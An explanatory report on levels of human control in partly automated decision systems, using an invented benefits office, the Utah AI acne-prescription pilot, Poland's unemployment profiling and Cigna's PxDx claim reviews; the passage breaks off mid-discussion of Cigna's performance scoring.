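# Levels of human control and user understanding in partly automated decision systems

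## What is a partly automated decision, and who takes part in it?

In a partly automated decision system, software does some of the work of reaching a decision and a person does, or could do, the rest. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, courts to decide on bail, hospitals to read scans, and welfare agencies to decide who gets a payment. A car that steers itself while a driver watches the road is another example. The software can be simple, since a short list of rules can fill the same role in an office as a large AI model.

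Public authorities define partly automated decisions broadly. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a decision is partly automated if the system makes an assessment that influences an officer, decides one step in a series, or only provides the officer with information, such as a software-written summary of a client's file. The guide excludes tasks that require no judgement, such as checking that an applicant has filled in every box or has reached an age set by regulation. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, also counts systems that only make recommendations as partly automated because, as *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) explains, the software has already selected which data matter and drawn inferences from them before a recommendation appears.

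Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) partly automates its decisions on visitor records, the documents that let a visitor stay longer. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, software sorts the applications and sends complex ones to an officer for a full review. Routine ones get automatic approval on eligibility, after which an officer runs the security and criminal checks and makes the final decision. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* says that none of the department's AI tools can refuse an application or recommend a refusal, so only an officer can refuse one.

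### A benefits office

In an invented example, a benefits office receives 10,000 claims a year, and its system recommends refusing 1,000 of them. Of these recommendations, 800 are right because the claimant does not qualify, and 200 are wrong. A caseworker sees these 1,000 claims, and the office pays the other 9,000 without anyone looking at them.

If the caseworker agrees with every recommendation, 200 people lose money they qualify for. A caseworker who caught every error and made none would reverse 200 recommendations, which is a fifth of the files the caseworker reviews and 2% of all claims. The caseworker can only change refusals to payments. Some of the 9,000 payments may also be mistakes. The example has no figure for them, and a real office that worked this way would have none either, because nobody checks the payments.

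Four parties take part. The designer builds the software and decides which facts it reads and what appears on the caseworker's screen. The deploying organisation, here the benefits office, puts the software to use. It chooses how doubtful a claim must look before the system flags it (a stricter setting might have flagged 2,000), decides that a person will see only the flagged files, and sets the caseworker's workload. The operator is the person who works with the system and can act on, change or stop its output. Here that is the caseworker, but in other settings it could be a doctor, judge or driver. The decision subject is the person the decision concerns, here the claimant. "User" is a looser word for anyone who works with the system or relies on its result.

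The EU's AI Act calls the first two the provider and the deployer, and Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that these terms are also useful outside the law. They are a reminder that much of the control over a claim lies with people who never open the file. Before the caseworker sees any claims, someone else has already decided that 9,000 of them will get no human review.

The EDPS defines the operator as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system. This describes the operator an office should have. The EDPS also lists the operator's authority and ability among the things organisations wrongly take for granted, so it seems safer to leave both out of the definition and ask about them separately.

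Larger organisations divide the work among more people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hospital example in which a radiologist reads head scans with an AI tool, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the tool's performance over time. One person can hold two of these roles. The radiologist who uses the tool also oversees it whenever she corrects its report. Similarly, the caseworker both helps to produce refusals and checks them.

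### In, on and out of the loop

Three labels dominate discussion of the human's role. Human Rights Watch gave an early statement of them in *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report on robotic weapons. It sorted weapons into those that fire only on a human command (human in the loop), those that fire by themselves but that a human can override (human on the loop), and those that fire with no human input (human out of the loop).

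The labels also apply to the benefits office. The caseworker is in the loop if no refusal takes effect until the caseworker confirms it. The caseworker is on the loop if refusal letters go out automatically after, say, ten days unless someone stops them. Every human is out of the loop for the 9,000 payments. One office can therefore need two labels at once, and the question "is there a human in the loop?" can only be answered for a specific decision.

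Some researchers would drop the vocabulary of the "loop" altogether. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) trace the image to early work on the remote control of machines, where sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions back to the motors, and a person can be part of that circuit. They argue that a decision about a loan or a benefit has no such return path. They also point to confusion with another meaning, in which keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed, usually without expecting them to act. A caseworker who received a copy of every refusal would be in the loop in that sense but would control nothing. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, to describe using the phrase to make a system look safer than it is.

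The complaint about the image is fair, but there is still a real question behind the labels, which is what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux redefine the first two labels by the answer. A human in the loop is a gate, because no decision results without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is a switch, because the decision goes ahead by default unless the person uses their power to stop or change it. If the caseworker in the benefits office is on sick leave, a gate leaves the refusals unissued, while a switch lets all 1,000 go out, including the 200 wrong ones.

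Sources differ on the third label. *Losing Humanity* uses it for systems with no human involved, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has a human "over the loop", who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, as a benefits manager might do by reading a monthly report on refusals. An override can also be so hard to use that it hardly counts as one. Human Rights Watch cites an American gun system for shooting down incoming rockets, which gave its operator about half a second to override it. The organisation therefore classed weapons with very limited supervision as fully autonomous, even where a human was nominally on the loop.

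Gates vary just as much, and two short cases show it.

A clerk must click "approve" on every case before the system can proceed, and does so several hundred times a day. The screen shows a name, a reference number and the button.

A doctor examines a patient, concludes that pneumonia is likely, and only then opens the software's risk score. The score is low. The doctor looks again at the X-ray, orders a blood test, and decides.

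Both people are in the loop, and both are gates, since nothing happens until they act. But without the software, the doctor would still have a diagnosis, while the clerk would have no view about any of the cases. Baum and Laux acknowledge this limit of their scheme. They use a clerk of this kind to show that someone can be a necessary link in a decision without overseeing it, and their counterpart to the doctor is a judge who weighs a reoffending score against independent legal reasoning. To tell such people apart, they add a second test, which asks whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the system. Wilson and colleagues would ask who goes first, what the person can see, and whether stepping in has any effect. Engineers have also drawn up scales with many more steps between manual and automatic, but a finer scale of who acts when would still not show how much thought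 the person gives a case before clicking.

### What the person may do, can do, and appears to do

It helps to distinguish between what the rules and the screen allow a person to do, what the person can do on an ordinary working day, and what everyone believes the person does. All three can differ within the same office.

Formal discretion is the choice the rules or the interface give the operator. If the manual allows the caseworker to reverse any recommended refusal, and the screen has a button for it, the caseworker has full formal discretion over 1,000 files. Effective discretion is the choice the operator can make in practice, given the available information, time, skill, authority and incentives. If a proper check of a claim takes half an hour and the schedule allows five minutes, the caseworker can still press the button but has no basis for doing so on most files.

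The distinction predates current software. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, reviewed research on "street-level" officials such as welfare workers, teachers and police officers. He found that "discretion" refers both to the freedom that a rule-maker grants and to the way officials use it. In a 1969 definition that this research often quotes, the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis based discretion on the "effective limits" on an officer's power. Hupe also discusses Tony Evans's contrast between de jure discretion, an official right to decide, and de facto discretion, the power to act whether or not anyone has recognised it. An official can therefore also have the power to influence a decision without the right to make it. For example, a caseworker with no right to reverse a refusal might learn that re-entering the claimant's rent in a different field changes the recommendation.

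Beliefs about the person's part are a separate matter again, and they can be wrong even when every official statement is true. IRCC says that its officers control every final decision. Applicants say that they cannot tell what part the software played, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, which describes automated sorting that shapes outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal. Both accounts can hold at once. In the benefits office, a refused claimant who reads "a caseworker has reviewed your claim" will probably picture someone reading the file. The designer may picture the same thing, and worry less about the 200 errors because of it. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" where people carry the responsibility for preventing harm without the means to do so. (Whether a brief human look makes a decision a human one in law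 is a further question, with its own tests.)

An override is an operator's decision to depart from the system's recommendation, and the override rate is the share of cases in which that happens. If the caseworker pays 50 of the 1,000 claims that the system would refuse, the override rate is 5%. The rate is easy to calculate, but it doesn't measure whether the overrides are correct. If 200 of the 1,000 refusals are wrong, a caseworker who reverses exactly those 200 has an override rate of 20%, and so does one who reverses 200 at random. The random reversals would correct only about 40 errors, pay about 160 people who do not qualify, and leave about 160 wrong refusals in place. Override rates also change for reasons that have little to do with the software's mistakes. Pokharel, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, found that overrides in the allocation of scarce housing rose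 when departures freed places, and that they peaked on Mondays and early in the fiscal year.

Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Each file on the caseworker's desk ends up in one of four places:

| | The recommended refusal is right (800 files) | The recommended refusal is wrong (200 files) |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker confirms it | Correct refusal | Overreliance: a claimant loses money owed |
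| Caseworker overrides it | Underreliance: the office pays someone who does not qualify | Correct override |

Gaube and colleagues call the ideal "appropriate reliance", which here would mean 800 confirmations and 200 overrides. People often fall short of it. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advising, cites research in which people misjudged when to override and when to defer, even when they had information the algorithm lacked. Overreliance harms the claimant, who may appeal, whereas underreliance harms the office, and the person who benefits has no reason to complain.

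Automation bias, one cause of overreliance, is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. Suppose the system recommends refusing a claim because the claimant earns too much, but a payslip in the file shows that the claimant does not. A caseworker who has the payslip open and still confirms the refusal, assuming the computer must be right, is showing automation bias. If the payslip never reached the file, the caseworker has still followed a wrong recommendation, but not because of automation bias. The office would have to change how the caseworker treats the software's advice to prevent the first error, and what goes into the file to prevent the second.

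How the caseworker interprets a recommendation depends on their mental model of the software, which is their working idea of what it does, what information it has and when it fails. Suppose the caseworker believes that the software processes the letters claimants attach, when it processes only the boxes on the form. If a claimant attaches a hospital letter explaining a missed appointment, the caseworker will assume the software has already taken it into account and will let the refusal stand. A colleague who knows that the software uses only the boxes would read the letter before deciding.

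## What degrees of human control lie between manual and fully automatic?

A caseworker can decide a claim entirely by hand, or software can pay it without anyone reviewing it. Many other arrangements lie between these. Engineers began to number them in the 1970s, and most later schemes either refine that numbering or were proposed as objections to it.

### The ten levels

The best-known list of these degrees of control comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied remotely controlled vehicles that search the sea bed and pick up objects from it, and how the operator's control varies with the degree of automation. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the two engineers made the list to counter the popular view at the time that a system was either automated or not.

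Most writers now quote the list as worded in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, a 2000 article by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. The right-hand column below applies each level to a claim in the invented benefits office.

| Level | What the computer does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The caseworker reads the claim, works out the entitlement and writes the letter |
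| 2 | Sets out all the options | The screen lists every outcome the rules allow |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows two: refuse, or ask for a payslip |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen shows "refuse", and the caseworker writes whichever letter seems right |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The caseworker clicks "confirm" and the refusal goes out |
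| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The refusal goes out after ten days unless the caseworker stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The refusal goes out and the caseworker gets a copy |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The caseworker can look the refusal up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | The caseworker hears only of refusals that the software rates as unusual |
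| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | No caseworker hears of the refusal or can affect it |

Different steps on the scale change different things. Each step up to level 4 gives the computer more of the search for an option, but the person still has to act. Levels 5 and 6 concern permission. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards, and they do not specify whether a caseworker who hears of a refusal can still reverse it. The numbers therefore rank the arrangements but do not measure the distance between them, so going from level 2 to 3 cannot be said to give up as much control as going from 8 to 9.

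A single level can also cover very different situations. In the 1978 wording, the computer at level 6 informed the person in plenty of time to stop the action. Under the 2000 wording, the person has a restricted time, which could be ten days to stop a letter or half a second to stop a gun.

The benefits office operates at two levels on the list. Its 1,000 recommended refusals are at level 5 because each one requires the caseworker's click. Its 9,000 payments are at level 8 if the caseworker can look them up, and at level 10 if nobody can. Level 5 therefore describes only a tenth of the office's claims.

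The list is harder to apply when a doctor suspects pneumonia, opens the software's risk score and then looks at the X-ray again. Read strictly, this is level 1, with no help at all, because the software proposes no treatment. But the doctor looked at the X-ray again because of the score. The list covers choosing and acting, but software can influence a decision well before anyone chooses.

### Four stages, each with its own level

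Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with this by dividing the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, so a system has four levels instead of the single level it had on the older list. Under this scheme, the doctor's software is highly automated at the analysing stage but not automated at the choosing stage.

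Suppose the benefits office's software reads only the boxes on the claim form. Gathering is partly manual, since claimants fill in the boxes and a caseworker may open the letters they attach. Analysis is almost fully automatic for all 10,000 claims, because the software compares each form with the rules. At the third stage, the software chooses alone for the 9,000 payments but only suggests the 1,000 refusals. At the last stage, the software does nearly everything, since it transfers the money and, after a click, sends the refusal letter.

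The profile helps to locate a fault. The payslip that never reached the file, for instance, is a failure at the gathering stage. The profile also distinguishes offices that the older list puts at the same level. In one office, the caseworker telephones the employer about the claimant's wages, and the software only does the arithmetic. In another, the software takes the wages from a tax database and shows only the result. In both, the software waits for the caseworker to click before it refuses a claim, so both are at level 5, but the second caseworker has far less to check the result against.

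Canada's immigration department follows the same pattern. It uses a good deal of automated analysis to sort visitor applications, but an officer makes any decision to refuse one. Applicants' complaints about the software are mostly about the automated analysis.

The line between analysing and choosing is not always clear. If an office has a rule to refuse every claim with a risk score above 70, the software that calculates the score in effect makes the choice, even if it is officially described as only analysing. A profile based on the software's manual would miss this, because it depends on what the office does with the score.

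### From approval to veto

Baum and Laux, whose distinction between gates and switches appeared earlier, accept that the levels put machine authority in order and don't want to replace them, but they object to how the scale treats one step. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes. On the scale, this is one of nine increments, but in their account it changes the person's causal role from a gate to a switch. They call the gate's role constitutive, because the person's act is part of what makes the decision, and the switch's role corrective.

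Suppose the caseworker has time to read only 600 of the 1,000 recommended refusals and judges all 600 correctly. If the 200 errors are spread evenly across the files, the caseworker reverses 120 of them. The other 80 are in the 400 unread files.

- At level 5, those 400 files wait. The 80 people who qualify have no money yet, and the other 320 have no answer.
- At level 6, 400 refusal letters go out when the ten days end, and 80 people who qualify have lost their claim unless they appeal.

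The caseworker has done the same work at both levels. At level 5, the shortage of staff leaves a backlog of 400 files, which a manager will notice. The delay can still do harm, since a late payment can be as bad as a refusal for someone behind on the rent. At level 6, all 1,000 cases are closed on time, so there is no backlog to alert the manager to the shortage.

It is also harder to tell at level 6 than at level 5 whether a caseworker was involved in a refusal. At level 5, a caseworker has to click to approve every refusal, even if they give it little thought. At level 6, a refusal goes ahead unless someone stops it, so the caseworker may have read it and agreed, or may never have opened it. Baum and Laux say that a person who watches and deliberately does nothing makes no causal difference to that decision, but still does much of what oversight consists of, because they would have vetoed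 a faulty one. The office's records, however, don't distinguish that caseworker from one who wasn't watching.

A single case does not show which kind of control a person has. When a caseworker stops a refusal on the eighth day, the payment that follows depends on that caseworker just as much as it would have at level 5. The difference is in what happens to the cases the caseworker does not touch. A well-publicised case in which an alert employee caught the computer's mistake is therefore very weak evidence of how an organisation has arranged its control.

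More time, better information and a lighter workload would give the caseworker more control at both level 5 and level 6, but at level 6 the caseworker would still have only a veto. A designer who moves from level 5 to level 6 to save time may see the change as small. The difference in staff hours may be small, but the system no longer needs the caseworker's approval to act.

### During, after and before

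Baum and Laux then divide corrective control by its timing. A person can correct during the decisions, as when a caseworker goes through the refusals within the ten-day window. A person can also correct after the decisions, as when a manager reads last month's refusals, notices that the software keeps misjudging seasonal workers, and has the setting changed. The third kind consists of limits set before the decisions, such as a rule that the software may never propose to refuse a claimant over 80.

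Only control during the decisions can change the decision in hand. The manager's correction comes too late for the seasonal workers the office refused last month, although it may help next month's applicants. The office could reopen the old cases, but that would be a new decision, and someone would have to start it. A review counts as control during the decisions if it comes before they take effect, however long the delay. For example, an office might hold its refusals for a month and release them only after a review.

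Limits set in advance resemble ordinary design, since every design choice restricts what a system will do later. Baum and Laux count such limits as control only if the person sets them for a particular use of a running system and can revise them after seeing how it behaves. They think this kind of control may still be possible when software acts too fast or too often for anyone to follow.

The example of a car shows how one person can hold several kinds of control at once. The car changes lanes only when the driver confirms, so for lane changes the driver is a gate. It picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, which makes the driver a switch. In an emergency it brakes faster than anyone could react, so the driver can only adjust the sensitivity beforehand, if the maker allows it.

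Their second test, which is independent of the first, is whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement without the system. Baum and Laux call an arrangement complementary if it passes this test and hybrid if the person's judgement depends on what the system supplies. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through a computer-generated overlay works in a hybrid arrangement, which is also a gate because the operation stops when the surgeon stops. A safety operator who watches warehouse robots on camera and steps in using independent judgement works in a complementary arrangement, which is also a switch.

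The most troubling combination is a person who can override the system but whose judgement comes from it. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who supervises software that warns of patients in danger. After long use, the clinician has learned to see danger the way the software does, even when overriding it. The clinician has therefore partly lost the ability to notice what the system misses, which is an overseer's job. The same could happen to the caseworker after some years of reading claims through the software's categories.

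The test identifies people who are unable to check the system, but because of the phrase "in principle", it misses those who could check it and never do. A caseworker who knows the rules and has the file passes because they could work out the entitlement by hand, even if they have not done so for any claim this year.

### How the computation calls on the person

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, arrive at a different classification by treating the person as one component of a computation. They borrow the oracle machine from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute in principle. An oracle machine is a program that at certain points puts a question to an outside source, called the oracle, and continues with the answer. Here the oracle is a human, who may be wrong or inconsistent.

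What matters in their scheme is the number of real queries. A query is real if the program's path forks at that point and the branches do not all lead to the same set of possible results. If the benefits software asks the caseworker for a comment that nothing afterwards reads, the query is not real. Nor does it become real because the person could press an emergency stop, since stopping only prevents a result. This gives three types:

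- In *trivial monitoring* there is no real query. The machine's result depends on the claim alone, and the person can only let the process continue or halt it.
- In *endpoint action* there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the result. If *x* is the claim, *m*(*x*) the file that the machine prepares from it and *h* the person's judgement, the decision is *h*(*m*(*x*)). Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
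- In *involved interaction* there is more than one real query, with no limit necessarily fixed in advance, and each question can depend on earlier answers. This is a Turing reduction.

Their example is a route planner, which can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or plan the journey with the driver, starting with where and when to go. The caseworker who can turn a refusal into a payment acts at the endpoint. The interaction is involved when a caseworker corrects the claimant's rent, has the software recalculate, asks for a month-by-month breakdown and then corrects something else.

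This scheme and the causal one classify the clerk who clicks "approve" on every case differently. Baum and Laux place the clerk in the loop, since the process cannot finish without the clerk's approval. But if the clerk can only approve a case or hold it up, Chiodo and colleagues would call this trivial monitoring, which they match with a human *on* the loop, because the clerk cannot change the outcome.

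Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction for two main reasons. A machine that can query a human oracle repeatedly can solve more problems than one that can query the same person only once. Each real query also reveals something about what the machine is doing at that point, which splits one large black box into several smaller ones. However, it is harder to say who was responsible for a result that emerges from a long exchange.

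These arguments are based on the structure of computations and deserve somewhat less weight when applied to people, who, unlike oracles, get tired after many questions. The paper acknowledges that humans do not behave like abstract oracles and gives an example of two formally equivalent designs that differ in practice. A fixed series of 20 yes-or-no questions is formally equivalent to one choice from a menu of 2^20 (1,048,576) options, but a person can answer the questions and could never use the menu. It is also hard to tell which type a real system belongs to, because a program can ask a person for a judgement and then ignore or even reverse the answer. This does not show on the screen, so detecting it requires analysing the whole program.

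### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot program in Utah moves through several of these arrangements within a year. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced an app that can issue first prescriptions for acne without an office visit. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), adults fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and in 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, where appropriate, a prescription.

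The physicians' role shrinks in three stages, though published accounts differ on the details. For the first 100 patients, physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it. ABC News quotes the company as saying that two physicians review each one independently, while ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one physician. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, daily according to ASCO AI in Oncology and at least weekly according to the company's statement. In the third stage, physicians check only a sample, weekly according to one account, while the other says they check 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation.

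| Stage | Ten levels | Gate or switch | Real queries to a physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 5 | Gate | None if the physician can only approve or block; one if the physician can choose another treatment |
| Up to 500 patients | 7 | Neither for the prescription in hand; correction afterwards | None |
| Later patients | 7 for reviewed cases, 8 or 9 for the rest | As above, on a sample | None |

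The pilot goes from level 5 to level 7, skipping level 6, so prescriptions never wait for a set time in which a physician could stop them. In the second stage, a physician sees every case, but only after the patient has the prescription, so supervision is less close than it may sound. A physician who disagrees can contact the patient or have the system changed. Sheridan and Verplank's scale fits the third stage less well because it has no level for sampling. Most prescriptions will be issued without any physician seeing them, and if the software decides which cases to escalate, those cases are at level 9.

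The company says that each move to the next stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If agreement stayed at 95% among 500 patients with one prescription each, 25 would receive a treatment that a physician would have disputed. In the third stage, there would be 50 such cases in every 1,000, and a random 10% sample would contain about five. A disputed acne cream may still be right, and the company says actual agreement is above 96%. How much an agreement rate proves also depends on whether physicians look at the face scan before or after they see the app's choice.

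The limits that people set in advance apply throughout. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the app can select only from preapproved treatments, offers no oral drugs and does not cover severe acne. The preapproved list limits the harm a wrong prescription can do, but it protects less against the app failing to recognise a skin condition other than acne. The company's agreement with the state, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), runs for 12 months, makes the company fully responsible for monitoring, and allows changes to the safety protocol only in writing with every party's signature. It also states that the arrangement is not an endorsement by the state.

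Critics had already objected to similar pilots. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about an earlier pilot run by another company, Doctronic. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In May, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) of designs in which physicians review only the first cases, so that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

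That is right about the individual prescription, since no physician has to approve the 300th one. But someone in the state government still has to approve the move to the next stage. Whether this is enough depends on what that official sees. The approval is a substantial check if it rests on a physician's reading of every case from the previous stage, but the official has much less evidence once only samples are reviewed.

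### Objections to the scales

Some researchers think that numbering levels starts from the wrong question. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) centres design on interdependence, meaning what the human and the machine each need from the other to do their part. A level shows which of them performs a task, but not who depends on whom while the task is under way.

An office's level of control is not enough to predict how software failures and caseworkers' mistakes will affect it. Consider two offices at level 5. In the first, the software cannot assess a claim until the caseworker has typed in the claimant's handwritten letter, and the caseworker cannot decide without the software's calculation. In the second, the software works from the form and the caseworker from the paper file, and their work comes together only at the final click. If the software fails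 for a day, the first office stops, while the second continues more slowly. If the caseworker misreads a letter, the error enters the software's assessment only in the first office.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, raises a different objection, that the scale is built so that more automation always means less human control. He proposes putting the two on separate axes. An airbag has high automation and low human control, as it should, because no one has time to intervene. Riding a bicycle or playing the piano combines high control with low automation, and a mousetrap has little of either. For complex tasks that people do not yet understand well, he thinks designers should usually aim for high levels of both. One of his examples is the surgical robot, which lets a surgeon make more precise incisions in hard-to-reach places.

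Shneiderman also warns of dangers at both extremes. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic system that the manual did not describe and that pilots were not trained to override. At the other extreme, people with too much control make deadly mistakes that a simple interlock would prevent. One such interlock stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until the landing gear registers the ground. Shneiderman traces the standard levels for self-driving cars to the one-dimensional view.

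Shneiderman's argument only partly refutes the scale, which still holds when applied to a single decision. The surgical robot steadies the instrument and leaves the surgeon to choose where to cut. For each of those decisions taken separately, more control for the machine still means less for the person. But Shneiderman shows that a person can gain control over the outcome by giving up control over some of the steps, and a single number for the whole device can't represent this. The four-stage model can already represent a benefits office in which software gathers every wage record and tests every assumption the caseworker wants to try, while the caseworker decides. Shneiderman considers that model an improvement, but he thinks it still implies that full automation is the goal.

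Critics complained that the levels gave no guidance on how to design a system. Sheridan replies in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank never intended them to, and that such a list could take many different forms. Shneiderman quotes an earlier remark of Sheridan's, from 2000, that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected". This is a good reply to anyone who blames the 1978 report, but it does not defend those who later used the list as a plan for development. A 2012 US Defense Science Board report, cited by Shneiderman, called that use unproductive.

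Other defenders want to use the levels for more than vocabulary. David Kaber, an engineer at North Carolina State University, wrote the lead paper of a journal issue on the subject. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists some of the criticisms he addressed, including that designers should not use some of the levels at all and that the levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. In a published reply, Jamieson and Skraaning welcomed his proposal to bring teamwork and trust into the models. On using the levels to predict how well people will perform, they cited a 1985 complaint that such methods need large amounts of human performance data matched to the specific conditions of each new design. A benefits office deciding between approval and veto has no such data about its own caseworkers until it has tried one of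 those arrangements.

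## How much choice does the person keep in practice?

A caseworker at level 5 of the scale has formal discretion over all 1,000 recommended refusals, but may have much less in practice. Documents and testimony from three real systems show why. One scored unemployed people in Poland, another reviews medical claims for the American insurer Cigna, and the third recommends enforcement action to immigration officials at the UK Home Office. In all three, operators had at least nominal power to disagree with the software.

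### What the operator can see and enter

In 2014, Poland's job centres began sorting every unemployed person into one of three profiles. A clerk asked each person a fixed set of questions, software scored the answers, and the profile determined which kinds of help the person could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 predetermined answers.

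A list like that limits the clerk as well as the software. Suppose a man can't take a job because the only bus from his village arrives an hour after the shift starts, and the closest answer on the list is a general one about distance. The clerk may know that a loan for a moped would solve the problem, but has nowhere to enter that solution.

HIIG reports that 2% of unemployed people in Poland were placed in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the government's plan to scrap the profiling system, single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in profile III, which in practice reduced their chances of getting help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that profiling shut many people out of employment programmes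 and gave them no right of appeal.

Clerks could change a profile, and they reportedly did so for about 0.6% of people. HIIG says that the rules made changes difficult. The government's own evaluation makes it unlikely that clerks made so few changes because they thought the profiles were right. It found, according to AlgorithmWatch, that 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. These answers suggest that clerks were leaving in place results from a tool that many of their offices did not value. They do not show how many profiles were wrong, because they came from offices and not from a check of individual profiles.

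Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took the scheme to the Constitutional Court, mainly on the formal ground that parliament should have set out in statute which data the tool could use. The court agreed in 2018. The tool went out of use in 2019, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020).

### Seconds per claim

Cigna's system is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Its software compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If the pair is on an approved list, Cigna pays. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor the company employs to decide on claims.

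ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported in 2023 with The Capitol Forum that Cigna's doctors had used this method to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. Internal records showed that doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or 100 hours for all 300,000. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, the full-time work of about 78 doctors over those two months, and Cigna could not have obtained that much time just by telling its doctors to be careful.

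The default outcome mattered as much as the speed. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing off a batch of 50 refusals took about ten seconds. Every claim in the batch would be refused unless the doctor took an extra step, and the process did not require opening the patient's file. Two former doctors also complained that the claims lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender.

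In a published rebuttal, Cigna said that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, that it affects payment after treatment and not the treatment itself, and that a doctor's office can resubmit a refused claim with a corrected code. It also said that the process automatically pays 94% of the claims it covers, and that its refusals make up less than 1% of all Cigna claims. In Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, the company says that a physician reviews each mismatched claim individually and receives no more than 50 at a time.

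Doctors do not look at claims that the software pays, so the 94% figure is not relevant to the complaint about the 1.2 seconds. If the 300,000 refusals were the other 6%, the software went through 5 million claims in those two months and paid 4.7 million of them without a doctor. To judge the doctors' discretion, one would need to know how often a doctor who received a mismatched claim decided to pay it anyway, which is not measured by either figure.

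Cigna's better argument is that the task is simple. It lists more than 200 diagnoses that justify a vitamin D test, and a doctor can quickly confirm that a claim has none of them. But a doctor who does only that adds almost nothing to the software, and some claims need more. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 vitamin D test that confirmed a deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the file and found that the test was justified. This one case does not show how many of the 300,000 refusals were wrong.

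A congressional committee and the US Department of Labor opened inquiries, and patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge found that three of the six plaintiffs had never had an insurance claim go through Cigna's PxDx algorithm, but let a legal claim for breach of fiduciary duty proceed. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) reports that Cigna had argued that a medical director made the decisions because doctors controlled PxDx. The judge replied that the insurance plan did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". In that part of the ruling, the judge was deciding whether the patients had alleged enough to continue, and made no finding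 about how Cigna's doctors worked.

The case was still open in August 2026. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that both sides were still questioning witnesses. It lists 29 October as the proposed date for the patients to ask the court for class-action status. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

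### Performance targets

The way an employer measures its staff can limit how long they spend reading a case, even when the software sets no time limit. Debby Day, a Cigna medical director until 2022, worked mostly on cases in which nurses, not PxDx, had recommended a refusal or were unsure. Her account in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) shows how a target can narrow a doctor's choice, whether a person or software makes the recommendation.

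Cigna gave each type of case a "handle time", which was four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. It sent more than 70 doctors a monthly spreadsheet that let them compare their output. Rucker and Armstrong worked out a formula that matched the scores of 87% of the doctors on it:

score = (cases decided × minutes allotted per case) ÷ minutes worked

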